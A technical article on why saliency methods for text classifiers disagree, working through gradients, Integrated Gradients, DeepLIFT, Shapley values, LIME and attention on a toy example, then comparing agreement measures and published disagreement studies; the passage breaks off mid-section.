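# Why saliency methods disagree on text classifiers, and how the disagreement can be reduced

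## What saliency methods compute

A text classifier is a trained model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a given review was classified as positive. A saliency method, also called a feature attribution method, partially explains a single prediction. The explanation is a list of numbers giving the importance of each token (a word or a piece of a word) in the text.

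Researchers have proposed dozens of saliency methods over the last decade, as Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of the field. Each method has its own definition of importance, so two correct calculations on the same model and the same text can rank different words highest, even when the text has only three words.

### From tokens to a class score

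Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, describe the steps that two quite different neural classifiers share. Each classifier first splits the text into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of perhaps 300 numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. A second network then computes a new vector for each token, called a hidden representation, that takes the context into account. This network may be an LSTM, which processes the tokens in order, or a Transformer, in which each token's representation can depend on every other token. The classifier then merges the hidden representations into one vector for the whole text, and a final network, the decoder, turns that vector into a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A saliency method explains one of these scores, usually that of the predicted class, written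 f below.

Many methods use derivatives of f. A word can't be changed by a small amount, but its embedding can, so the derivative for a single token is a vector with one entry for every dimension of the embedding, which the method must reduce to one number. A common choice is the vector's length, which is never negative and so doesn't show whether the token counts for or against the class. Another is the sum of the entries, often after multiplying each by the matching entry of the embedding. The sum keeps the sign but lets positive and negative entries cancel. If one token has the derivatives (3, −3) and another has (1, 1), the first is more important by length (4.2 against 1.4), but the second is more important by sum (2 against 0).

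### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" is an unconvincing reason for calling a post atheist, but the explanation was probably faithful in giving it weight, because the word occurred in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

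Conversely, an explanation can list exactly the words a human reader would have picked even though the model relied on something else, and this mismatch is harder to notice.

### An example small enough to check by hand

Take the text "enjoyable, not bad", and let a, b and c be 1 if "enjoyable", "not" and "bad" are present and 0 if they are absent. The score for the positive class is

f = 2a + 3bc

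"Enjoyable" adds 2 to the score whichever other words are present. "Not" and "bad" together add 3, but neither adds anything without the other, so their effect is an interaction. The full text scores 5.

Several methods need a baseline, a reference input that stands for absent words. In this example the baseline is a = b = c = 0, which scores 0. In a real classifier it might be a row of padding tokens (meaningless filler) or a row of zero vectors. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend zero vectors for text, although no text corresponds to them. Their reason is that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, so a vector of length zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

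Each token in the example is represented by one number instead of a vector, so there is no vector to reduce to a single score. Each explanation below is written as three scores, in the order of the text.

### Gradients and leave-one-out

The gradient is the simplest saliency method. The score of an input is the partial derivative of f with respect to it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes this derivative as the difference that a tiny change in the input would make to the class score. In the example, the derivative is 2 for a, 3c for b and 3b for c, so the scores are (2, 3, 3) when all three words are present. The definition doesn't require the scores to add up to f, and here they add up to 8 although f is only 5, because the 3 points from "not bad" are counted once for each word.

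The gradient has a known weakness when a function saturates, or flattens out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x alone has raised the output from 0 to 1.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input. In a linear model, this gives each feature's exact contribution to the score, its weight times its value. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that the multiplication implicitly uses a baseline of zero. All inputs in the example equal 1, so the result is again (2, 3, 3).

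SmoothGrad responds to a different defect. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivatives of an image classifier can fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical, so they averaged the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) · Σ gradient(x + noise)

For their images, noise of 10% to 20% of the input range worked well, and using more than 50 copies changed the results little. In a text classifier, the noise has to be added to the embeddings. In the example, the derivative for b in a noisy copy is 3(1 + ε), where ε is the noise on c. The noise averages out to zero as n grows, so SmoothGrad approaches (2, 3, 3). Sarpong and Commey write the formula with absolute values inside the average, unlike the original. Positive and negative derivatives cannot cancel in that version, so anyone who reports SmoothGrad scores should say which version they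 used.

Leave-one-out, or occlusion, removes one token, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls, without using derivatives. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, distinguish such perturbation-based methods, which work from altered inputs, from gradient-based ones. Removing "enjoyable" lowers the score from 5 to 3, and removing "not" or "bad" alone lowers it to 2. The explanation is therefore (2, 3, 3), which matches the gradient's because f is linear in each variable when the other two are fixed.

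Leave-one-out can also fail when a model's output saturates. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output reaches its maximum as soon as either of two inputs is on. When both are on, switching off either one doesn't change the output, so each gets a score of 0. A review with both "superb" and "wonderful" could produce this pattern.

### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has travelled:

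IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At point α on the line in the example, a = b = c = α. The derivative for a is 2 everywhere, so "enjoyable" gets 2. The derivative for b is 3c, which equals 3α on this line, so it grows from 0 at the baseline to 3 at the full text and averages 1.5. The derivative for c has the same average, so the explanation is (2, 1.5, 1.5).

"Enjoyable" has moved from last place to first, even though the model has not changed, we know every detail of it, and both calculations are correct.

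The three scores add up to 5, the difference between the score of the text and that of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness and prove it for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. When each token has an embedding vector, completeness still holds if a token's score is the sum of the attributions to the vector's entries, but not if it is the length of the vector of attributions. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, and completeness gives a convenient check on whether that was enough points.

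The explanation depends a good deal on the choice of baseline. Suppose the baseline already contained "not", so that a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The baseline's score is still 0, but b never changes on the way to the full text, so "not" gets 0 and "bad" gets the whole 3. The explanation is then (2, 0, 3).

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline, called the reference, but needs no integral. It runs the network once on the text and once on the reference, computes the change in every neuron, and passes the change in the output back through the layers. This backward pass uses a multiplier at each neuron instead of the derivative. Under the standard Rescale rule, the multiplier of a nonlinear step is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. The contributions of all inputs again add up to the total change in the score.

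DeepLIFT works on the layers of a particular network, so calculating it requires more than a formula for f. Suppose the network computes bc as ReLU(b + c − 1), which equals bc when b and c are each 0 or 1. Between the reference and the full text, the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. "Not" and "bad" each receive 3 × 1/2, and the explanation is (2, 1.5, 1.5).

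DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with two networks that give identical outputs for every input. At the input (3, 1), the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT under this rule as independent of the implementation, but the counterexample is easy to verify and their entry looks like a mistake.

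### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Applied to text, the tokens are the players and the score is the payoff. One adds the tokens to an empty text in some order, notes how much each raises the score on its arrival, and averages over all possible orders. As a formula for M tokens, with f(S) for the score when only the tokens in the set S are present:

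φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain token i. In the example, "enjoyable" raises the score by 2 whenever it is added. "Not" raises it by 3 if "bad" is already present and by 0 otherwise, and "bad" comes before "not" in half of the orders. The values for "enjoyable", "not" and "bad" are therefore (2, 1.5, 1.5).

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree here because f contains a simple product. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the two methods differ for the minimum of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They consider a preference for either method "somewhat subjective".

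Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction; an absent feature gets zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, that feature's score does not fall. The proof assumes that the model's output for an incomplete text is already defined. In practice, a classifier needs something in place of the missing words, and different fillers lead to different Shapley values.

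The exact calculation requires a score for every subset of the M tokens. There are 2^M subsets, which makes the calculation infeasible beyond about 20 tokens. Practical methods therefore approximate it, and some build on LIME, an older method.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes random sets of words from the text, runs the classifier on each shortened text, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words are present. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Texts closer to the original count more in the fit, and a setting called the kernel width determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The user also limits how many words can receive a coefficient.

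Changing the kernel width alone can change LIME's explanation. If the kernel is so wide that all eight subsets of the example count equally, each coefficient is the mean score of the four subsets with the word minus the mean score of the four without it. For "not", this is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the explanation is (2, 1.5, 1.5). If the kernel is very narrow, almost all the weight falls on the full text and the three texts that lack one word, and the coefficients approach (2, 3, 3). The linear model also doesn't have to reproduce the classifier's score. With equal weights, it predicts 4.25 for the full text instead of 5.

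KernelSHAP keeps the regression and changes the weights. Lundberg and Lee derived the one weighting under which the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. A subset with k of the M tokens gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, which forces the linear model to match both. For three tokens the other six subsets all weigh 1/3, and the regression returns (2, 1.5, 1.5). On longer texts KernelSHAP has to make do with a sample of the subsets.

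Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are faster because they use the network's internals. Grad-SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the data. In practice, it samples a baseline together with a point on the line between that baseline and the input. Deep-SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the results as approximate Shapley values. With the zero baseline alone, both methods give (2, 1.5, 1.5) in the example. If half of the baselines contained the word "not", Grad-SHAP would average (2, 1.5, 1.5) with (2, 0, 3) to get (2, 0.75, 2.25), so "bad" would score highest.

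### Attention weights

Many text classifiers contain an attention layer, which assigns each hidden representation a weight between 0 and 1 and combines the representations in proportion to these weights. Each prediction produces one weight per token without extra computation, and the weights look like importance scores. Jukić and colleagues recount that researchers for some time regarded attention as inherently interpretable. Attention is not a saliency method in the same sense as the others, because it is part of the model rather than a calculation about the model. The formula f = 2a + 3bc, for example, has no attention layer and therefore no attention weights.

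There are good reasons to doubt that attention weights measure importance. Sundararajan and colleagues object that in an LSTM with attention, a token can also affect the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state, so the weights capture only part of its influence. The weights also apply to hidden representations, each of which may carry information from the whole text. And because the weights are never negative, they cannot show that a word counted against the predicted class. Jain and Wallace therefore compared attention weights with gradient-based scores in 2019. They expected sound measures of importance to largely agree, though they did not treat the gradients as ground truth. Later studies also compared saliency methods with one another.

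## How agreement between two explanations is measured

When two saliency methods explain the same prediction of the same trained classifier, any difference between their scores comes from the methods. Researchers also speak of disagreement when they apply one method to several models, or when they compare an explanation with the words that people marked as important. These comparisons often use the same formulas, so it's easy to mistake their results for measurements of disagreement between methods.

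### Disagreement between models, and with people

Training a classifier involves chance, for instance in the order of the training texts. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned the same language model 200 times per dataset, changing only the random seed. They explained the resulting classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation, which, like DeepLIFT, passes the output back through the network. In one dataset, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", which determined its class. Each model's explanation correlated almost perfectly with the average explanation of the others. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For sentences of that class, the correlation fell to about 0.7, where random explanations would give about 0.

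A saliency method can't score a word that isn't in the text, which probably accounts for much of the fall in agreement. But models trained from different seeds may also rely on different cues, so two conflicting explanations can each be faithful to their own model. Differences between models can't explain disagreement between two methods applied to the same model.

A method that samples at random can give different explanations of the same prediction each time it is run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, estimated Shapley values twice for the same model and the same rejected loan application. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest; the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Some of the apparent disagreement between methods may therefore be sampling error. Krishna and colleagues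 guarded against this by raising the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or by using far more samples than earlier work recommended.

Comparing a method's explanations with people's measures plausibility. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) used English posts in which annotators had marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. They trained each classifier to bring one method's scores closer to those marks. They then measured overlap by dividing the number of words that were both highest-scoring and marked by the number that were either. The overlap was 0.09 for LIME, 0.21 for both Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and 0.33 for attention weights. Each figure comes from a different classifier, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods on a single model, but they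 show that overlap with the words people marked can stay low even after training to increase it.

The annotators themselves don't agree closely on which words matter. For the same collection of posts, *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

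Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from American technology and financial companies, all of whom used saliency methods in their daily work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often encountered some form of disagreement between methods.

Of the 25 people asked what they meant by disagreement, 21 (84%) said the set of top features was the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Eighteen (72%) cared about the order within that set, and 19 (76%) cared whether a feature counted for or against the predicted class. Sixteen (64%) checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

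Twenty-four of the 25 people (96%) thought that raw scores from different methods were not directly comparable, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are different quantities. The sample is small and the quoted examples concern loans, so the percentages are weak evidence about people who work with text. Still, Krishna and colleagues derived their measures from these answers, which is why the measures use only ranks and signs.

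### Measures on the top-k tokens

Four of the six measures compare the top-k tokens, which are the k tokens with the largest absolute scores. Let A and B be two explanations of the same prediction, and let T_A and T_B be their sets of top-k tokens. The token with the largest absolute score has rank 1.

Feature agreement = |T_A ∩ T_B| / k

Rank agreement = |{i in T_A ∩ T_B : rank_A(i) = rank_B(i)}| / k

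Sign agreement = |{i in T_A ∩ T_B : sign_A(i) = sign_B(i)}| / k

Signed rank agreement = |{i in T_A ∩ T_B : rank_A(i) = rank_B(i) and sign_A(i) = sign_B(i)}| / k

All four measures range from 0 to 1. Each of the last three counts only some of the tokens that feature agreement counts, so none can exceed it.

Tied scores can make rank agreement ambiguous. For the text "enjoyable, not bad" from the previous section, leave-one-out scored the words (2, 3, 3) and Integrated Gradients scored them (2, 1.5, 1.5). With k = 2, the top words for leave-one-out are "not" and "bad", while those for Integrated Gradients are "enjoyable" and one of the other two words, which are tied. Feature agreement is 1/2 either way, but rank agreement is 0 or 1/2, depending on how the software breaks the ties. Ties are also common when LIME's word limit leaves many words with a score of exactly zero.

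### Measures on all tokens

The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of n features. For text, Krishna and colleagues used all the tokens. Rank correlation is Spearman's rho, which without ties equals

rho = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of token i. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement takes every pair of tokens and asks whether both explanations put the same one first:

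Pairwise rank agreement = (pairs ordered alike) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau, which Jain and Wallace had used in their earlier comparison, subtracts the pairs ordered oppositely before dividing:

tau = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information on different scales. For example, a pairwise agreement of 0.6 corresponds to a tau of only 0.2.

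Pearson's r works on the scores aᵢ and bᵢ themselves, with means ā and b̄:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²)

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when one explanation's scores are an increasing linear function of the other's. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) give a formula that does not subtract the means in the denominator. This looks like a mistake, because their formula would not give 1 for two identical explanations unless their scores averaged zero.

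A rank correlation also depends on whether features are ranked by their absolute or signed scores. In an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, a method gives four features the scores 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. The second feature ranks first by absolute score but would rank last if the signed scores were sorted from high to low. Studies that use different conventions can therefore report different correlations for the same explanations.

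### One sentence, eight answers

Jukić and colleagues constructed an example to show what is wrong with rank correlation. Two methods explain why a classifier found a sentence positive:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Most people would say that these explanations agree, because both attribute the classifier's output almost entirely to "great". The seven tokens form 21 pairs. Both methods rank "great" above the other six tokens, so they agree on 6 pairs. They order the other 15 pairs in opposite ways, so Kendall's tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43 and pairwise rank agreement is 6/21 = 0.29. The squared rank differences add up to 70, so Spearman's rho is −0.25. Pearson's r, however, is 0.99.

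Agreement on the top tokens depends on k. For k = 1, both sets contain only "great", and feature agreement is 1. For k = 3, A's set also contains "is" and "Rashomon", while B's also contains "The" and "old", so feature agreement drops to 1/3. It is lowest at k = 4, at 1/4, and then rises back to 1 at k = 7, where both sets contain the whole sentence. The scores are all positive and "great" comes first in both explanations, so rank, sign and signed rank agreement are also 1 at k = 1 and 1/3 at k = 3.

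### Ranks or raw scores?

Jukić and colleagues conclude that Pearson's r is a better measure of agreement than Kendall's tau, which compares ranks. Turning scores into ranks makes a difference of 0.01 between two irrelevant tokens count as much as a difference of 0.9 between a relevant and an irrelevant one. Ranks are also unstable among the top tokens when their scores are nearly equal. If the methods' scores differ only by a little noise, r will barely drop, whereas tau may drop sharply.

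This objection to ranks is sound, and it is stronger for longer texts. A review of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs, and in 17,955 of them neither token is among the ten most important. If two methods agree on those ten tokens and their order but rank the other 190 at random, tau averages only about 0.10.

But r has the opposite weakness, because one large score can hide disagreement about the other words. In the Rashomon example, the six small scores have a correlation of exactly −1 without "great", and including it raises r to 0.99. Any other scores between 0 and 0.06 for the six words in B would also have left r at about 0.99. That does no harm if the six words are irrelevant. But suppose that both methods give "great" 1.00, that A gives "old" 0.30 and B gives "Japanese" 0.30, and that every other score is zero. Then r is still 0.89, although the methods completely disagree about the second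 most important word, which a user who reads the top five features would want to know.

Jukić and colleagues also report that r was higher than tau across their datasets and models, and take this as a sign that minor differences between scores had lowered the rank-based agreement. But the higher values alone don't show that r is the better measure, because the two coefficients have different scales even when the data contain no irrelevant tail. For scores that follow a joint normal distribution, tau = (2/π) · arcsin(r), so an r of 0.50 corresponds to a tau of 0.33. For DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on an LSTM that separates subjective from objective sentences, they found a tau of 0.43 and an r of 0.64. The formula converts an r of 0.64 to a tau of 0.44, so the difference in scale could explain the whole gap. For the same methods on film reviews, they found a tau of 0.28 and an r of 0.60.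 There the formula gives a tau of 0.41, so the difference in scale explains only part of the gap. The conversion is only rough, since saliency scores are not normally distributed and the reported values are averages over many texts.

The interviewees' view of raw scores seems to count only partly against r. Multiplying all of one method's scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change r, so it can be used to compare LIME's coefficients with Shapley values on another scale. But r does not correct for a curved relation. If all the scores were positive and one method's were the squares of another's, both methods would rank the tokens identically, yet r would be below 1. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a study of explanations from different models, Thackshanaramana (2026) prefers Spearman's rho for the same reason as the interviewees, because practitioners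 and regulators work with rankings such as "prior convictions is the top factor", not with magnitudes.

Hwang and colleagues provide evidence that comparing magnitudes can miss changes that users would see. They repeatedly estimated Shapley values for a neural network that predicts credit problems, and compared the runs in pairs. Practically none of the pairs differed by more than a random reference level in the straight-line distance between their score vectors, but 49% did in the overlap of their top three features. The two reference levels come from different random models, which may account for part of the contrast, and straight-line distance is not the same as r. But the most important feature differed in 43% of the pairs, and that figure does not depend on a reference level.

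Differences in sign can produce the reverse of the Rashomon case. Schwarzschild and colleagues show two explanations with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. The rank correlation is perfect because the ranks use absolute scores, which are identical, even though some features count for the class in one explanation and against it in the other. If every sign were reversed, the Pearson correlation would be −1 and the Spearman correlation would still be 1. Three quarters of the interviewees would call that a disagreement, and Pearson correlation detects it better here. Because neither coefficient can replace the other, reporting both along with sign agreement makes a misleading result less likely.

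### Chance levels

A score of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated explanations would score. If two rankings of n tokens are random, each of the top k tokens in one is in the top k of the other with probability k/n, so the expected feature agreement is k/n. The two rankings have the same token at a given position with probability 1/n, so the expected rank agreement is 1/n for any k.

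Krishna and colleagues used k = 11 for news texts, which is a quarter of the average length, so the average text had about 44 tokens. The table lists the expected values under random ranking for a text of that length, next to the results for the Rashomon sentence.

| Measure | Rashomon sentence (7 tokens, k = 3) | Random rankings (44 tokens, k = 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.33 | 0.25 |
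| Rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | 0.33 | 0.13 if signs are random, 0.25 if all are positive |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.01 if signs are random, 0.02 if all are positive |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Spearman's rho | −0.25 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.43 | 0 |
| Pearson's r | 0.99 | 0 |

For these texts, a feature agreement of 0.3 is barely above chance, while a rank agreement of 0.1 is more than four times the chance level, although both scores look poor.

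Agreement scores for single texts also vary around the expected value. With 44 tokens and k = 11, the feature agreement of random rankings has a standard deviation of 0.11, so values from 0.14 to 0.36 are common. Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of 0.10 for 44 tokens and 0.32 for seven. The −0.43 of the Rashomon sentence would not be unusual for two random rankings. An average over thousands of texts varies much less, so even a small excess over chance can be reliable.

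The chance level can also be estimated from the data by shuffling the scores. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of speech classifiers trained with nine seeds. It measured the overlap of the top 20% of the scores before and after shuffling them. At the finest time resolution, LIME's overlap was mostly barely above the shuffled baseline, which the overlap alone would not have shown.

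Shuffling is a weak baseline, because any two methods that both give small scores to commas and articles will agree more than shuffled explanations do. Hwang and colleagues used a stricter baseline for ranks. They made randomly perturbed copies of one shared order and measured how much the copies differed from each other. The amount of perturbation is hard to choose, and they tried a range of values.

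### Text length and the choice of k

Chance agreement is k/n, so with a fixed k it is higher for short texts than for long ones. With k = 11, random rankings get a feature agreement of 0.55 on a text of 20 tokens and about 0.06 on one of 200. Two datasets can therefore differ in average feature agreement simply because one has shorter texts. Making k a fixed share of each text's length keeps the chance level constant. Some researchers instead choose k separately for each text, based on its saliency scores.

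Comparisons between kinds of data have the same problem. Krishna and colleagues set k = 5 for records of criminal defendants, which have seven features each. Two sets of five out of seven must share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings average 0.71. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on text than on such tables, and suggested that disagreement may worsen as the number of features grows. Some of that trend would appear in feature agreement and rank agreement even if the scores were random. Rank correlation doesn't have this problem, since its chance level is zero for any number of features.

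Varying k can show where in the rankings the methods agree most. On the defendants' records, rank agreement fell as k increased. Its chance level doesn't depend on k, so the fall means that the methods agreed better on the first positions than on later ones.

### Measures weighted toward the top ranks

Top-k measures ignore tokens ranked below k. In feature agreement, a token that slips from rank k to rank k + 1 is no longer counted, while a slip from rank 1 to rank k changes nothing. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either, behaves the same way but gives lower values for the same sets. If the feature agreement is F, the Jaccard index is F/(2 − F), so a feature agreement of two thirds corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.50. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024), a comparison of measures for text explanations,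 calls the index fairly coarse.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, wanted a measure under which a move from rank 1 to rank 10 counts for more than a move from rank 10 to rank 20. They chose rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel had introduced in 2010. It computes the feature agreement F_d at every depth d from 1 to n and takes a weighted average, with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step. In the form that Hwang and colleagues use for complete rankings,

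RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · F_d + pⁿ

where the sum runs over all depths and the last term makes two identical rankings score exactly 1. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few tokens, and a p close to 1 spreads it over the list.

With p = 0.5, the Rashomon sentence scores 0.73, which fits the impression that the explanations largely agree. Random rankings of seven tokens would average 0.28. With p = 0.9, the sentence scores 0.81, but random rankings would average 0.75, because most of the weight falls on depths where any two rankings of seven tokens overlap. The right p therefore depends on the length of the text and how many tokens people will read. Burger and colleagues chose p so that the top five tokens carried 90% of the weight for film reviews averaging 230 tokens. For texts averaging 11 tokens, they chose it so that the top two carried 95%.

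## How much saliency methods disagree on text classifiers

Between 2019 and 2022, four research groups measured how well different explanations of the same text classifier agree. They tested only LSTMs and DistilBERT, a lighter version of the Transformer BERT, so their figures may not hold for larger encoders or for generative language models used as classifiers. In 2024, a fifth group extended the measurements to models that write summaries.

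### Attention, gradients and leave-one-out

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), which read a text forwards and backwards, with an attention layer on top. The texts came from seven classification tasks and ranged from tweets about drug side effects to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 tokens. For each test text, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau to compare the attention weights with gradient scores and with leave-one-out scores.

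The gradient scores were equivalent to gradient times input without the sign. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing these scores, so they leave out any effect a word has by shifting attention to or from other words. Leave-one-out includes that effect, and its results were similar.

On six of the seven tasks, the average tau was 0.35 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and 0.29 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. On the seventh, a set of newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, no average exceeded 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed more with each other than either did with attention, with a tau 0.2 to 0.25 higher on average. Adding that difference to the averages for attention gives a tau of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between the two saliency methods, so they ordered roughly 75% to 80% of token pairs the same way.

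Agreement varied more among short texts than among long ones. For film-review sentences averaging 19 tokens, tau averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Tau between random rankings of 19 tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.17, so a low tau for one sentence is weak evidence of disagreement. For full film reviews averaging 179 tokens, the standard deviation was 0.07 or 0.08. The correlation with gradients was statistically significant for almost every full review but for fewer than 60% of the sentences, although the average tau was nearly the same.

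Jain and Wallace also replaced the LSTM with an encoder that computes each hidden representation from a single token alone. On the same seven tasks, tau between attention and gradients rose to 0.65–0.81. Attention weights can therefore agree fairly well with gradients, depending on the encoder.

### Five saliency methods on two architectures

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP with one another and with attention. They used the same BiLSTM design as Jain and Wallace and added DistilBERT, which they chose over BERT because it needs less computation. They trained each model with three random seeds on each of five datasets, explained 500 random test texts per dataset, and computed Kendall's tau over all tokens.

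Neely and colleagues left two pairs of methods out of their averages, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, because related methods can be expected to give similar scores. The other eight pairs had a mean tau of 0.27. For the BiLSTM the mean was 0.43, which corresponds to ordering 71% of token pairs the same way. For DistilBERT it was 0.11, or 55% of token pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

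Averaging the published values over the same eight pairs gives these results for each dataset:

| Dataset | Task | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a sentence | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of a film review | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Quora | Whether two questions are duplicates | 0.23 | 0.06 |

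Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement is lower for sentence pairs than for single texts. On the BiLSTM, the average tau is 0.27 for sentence pairs and 0.66 for single texts. On DistilBERT, the averages are 0.11 and 0.10, and the dataset with the highest agreement consists of sentence pairs. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a follow-up based on the same tau values, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that DistilBERT shows no clear difference between the two kinds of task.

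DistilBERT was more accurate than the BiLSTM on all five datasets, so low accuracy can't explain the low agreement between saliency methods on DistilBERT. On MNLI, it classified 78% of the test examples correctly, compared with 67% for the BiLSTM.

Changing the model affected agreement between some pairs of methods far more than others. On SST-2, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 with the BiLSTM but 0.05 with DistilBERT. Although Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, their average tau was 0.47 on the BiLSTM and 0.09 on DistilBERT.

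For DistilBERT, Neely and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all the layers into one score per token. Its average tau with the saliency methods was 0.17, close to the 0.18 for the BiLSTM's raw attention weights. On DistilBERT, attention agreed slightly better with the saliency methods than those methods agreed with one another.

Average tau can be near zero even when most methods highlight the same word. In the follow-up, it was 0.01 for an SST-2 sentence in which every method except Integrated Gradients highlighted "technically". It was 0.05 for an MNLI example in which the methods highlighted different words. The first example resembles the Rashomon sentence, whereas in the second a user would see the disagreement at once. Neely and colleagues also computed Spearman and Pearson correlations and report similar results, so the choice of tau alone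 probably doesn't account for the low values.

### How related methods inflate the averages

Jukić and colleagues repeated the comparison on both architectures with five seeds per model. They explained every text in the test sets, which would have taken too much computation with LIME, so they compared only DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP. Besides film reviews (IMDb) and single sentences from reviews (SST), they used sentences labelled as subjective or objective (SUBJ) and questions labelled by the type of answer expected (TREC).

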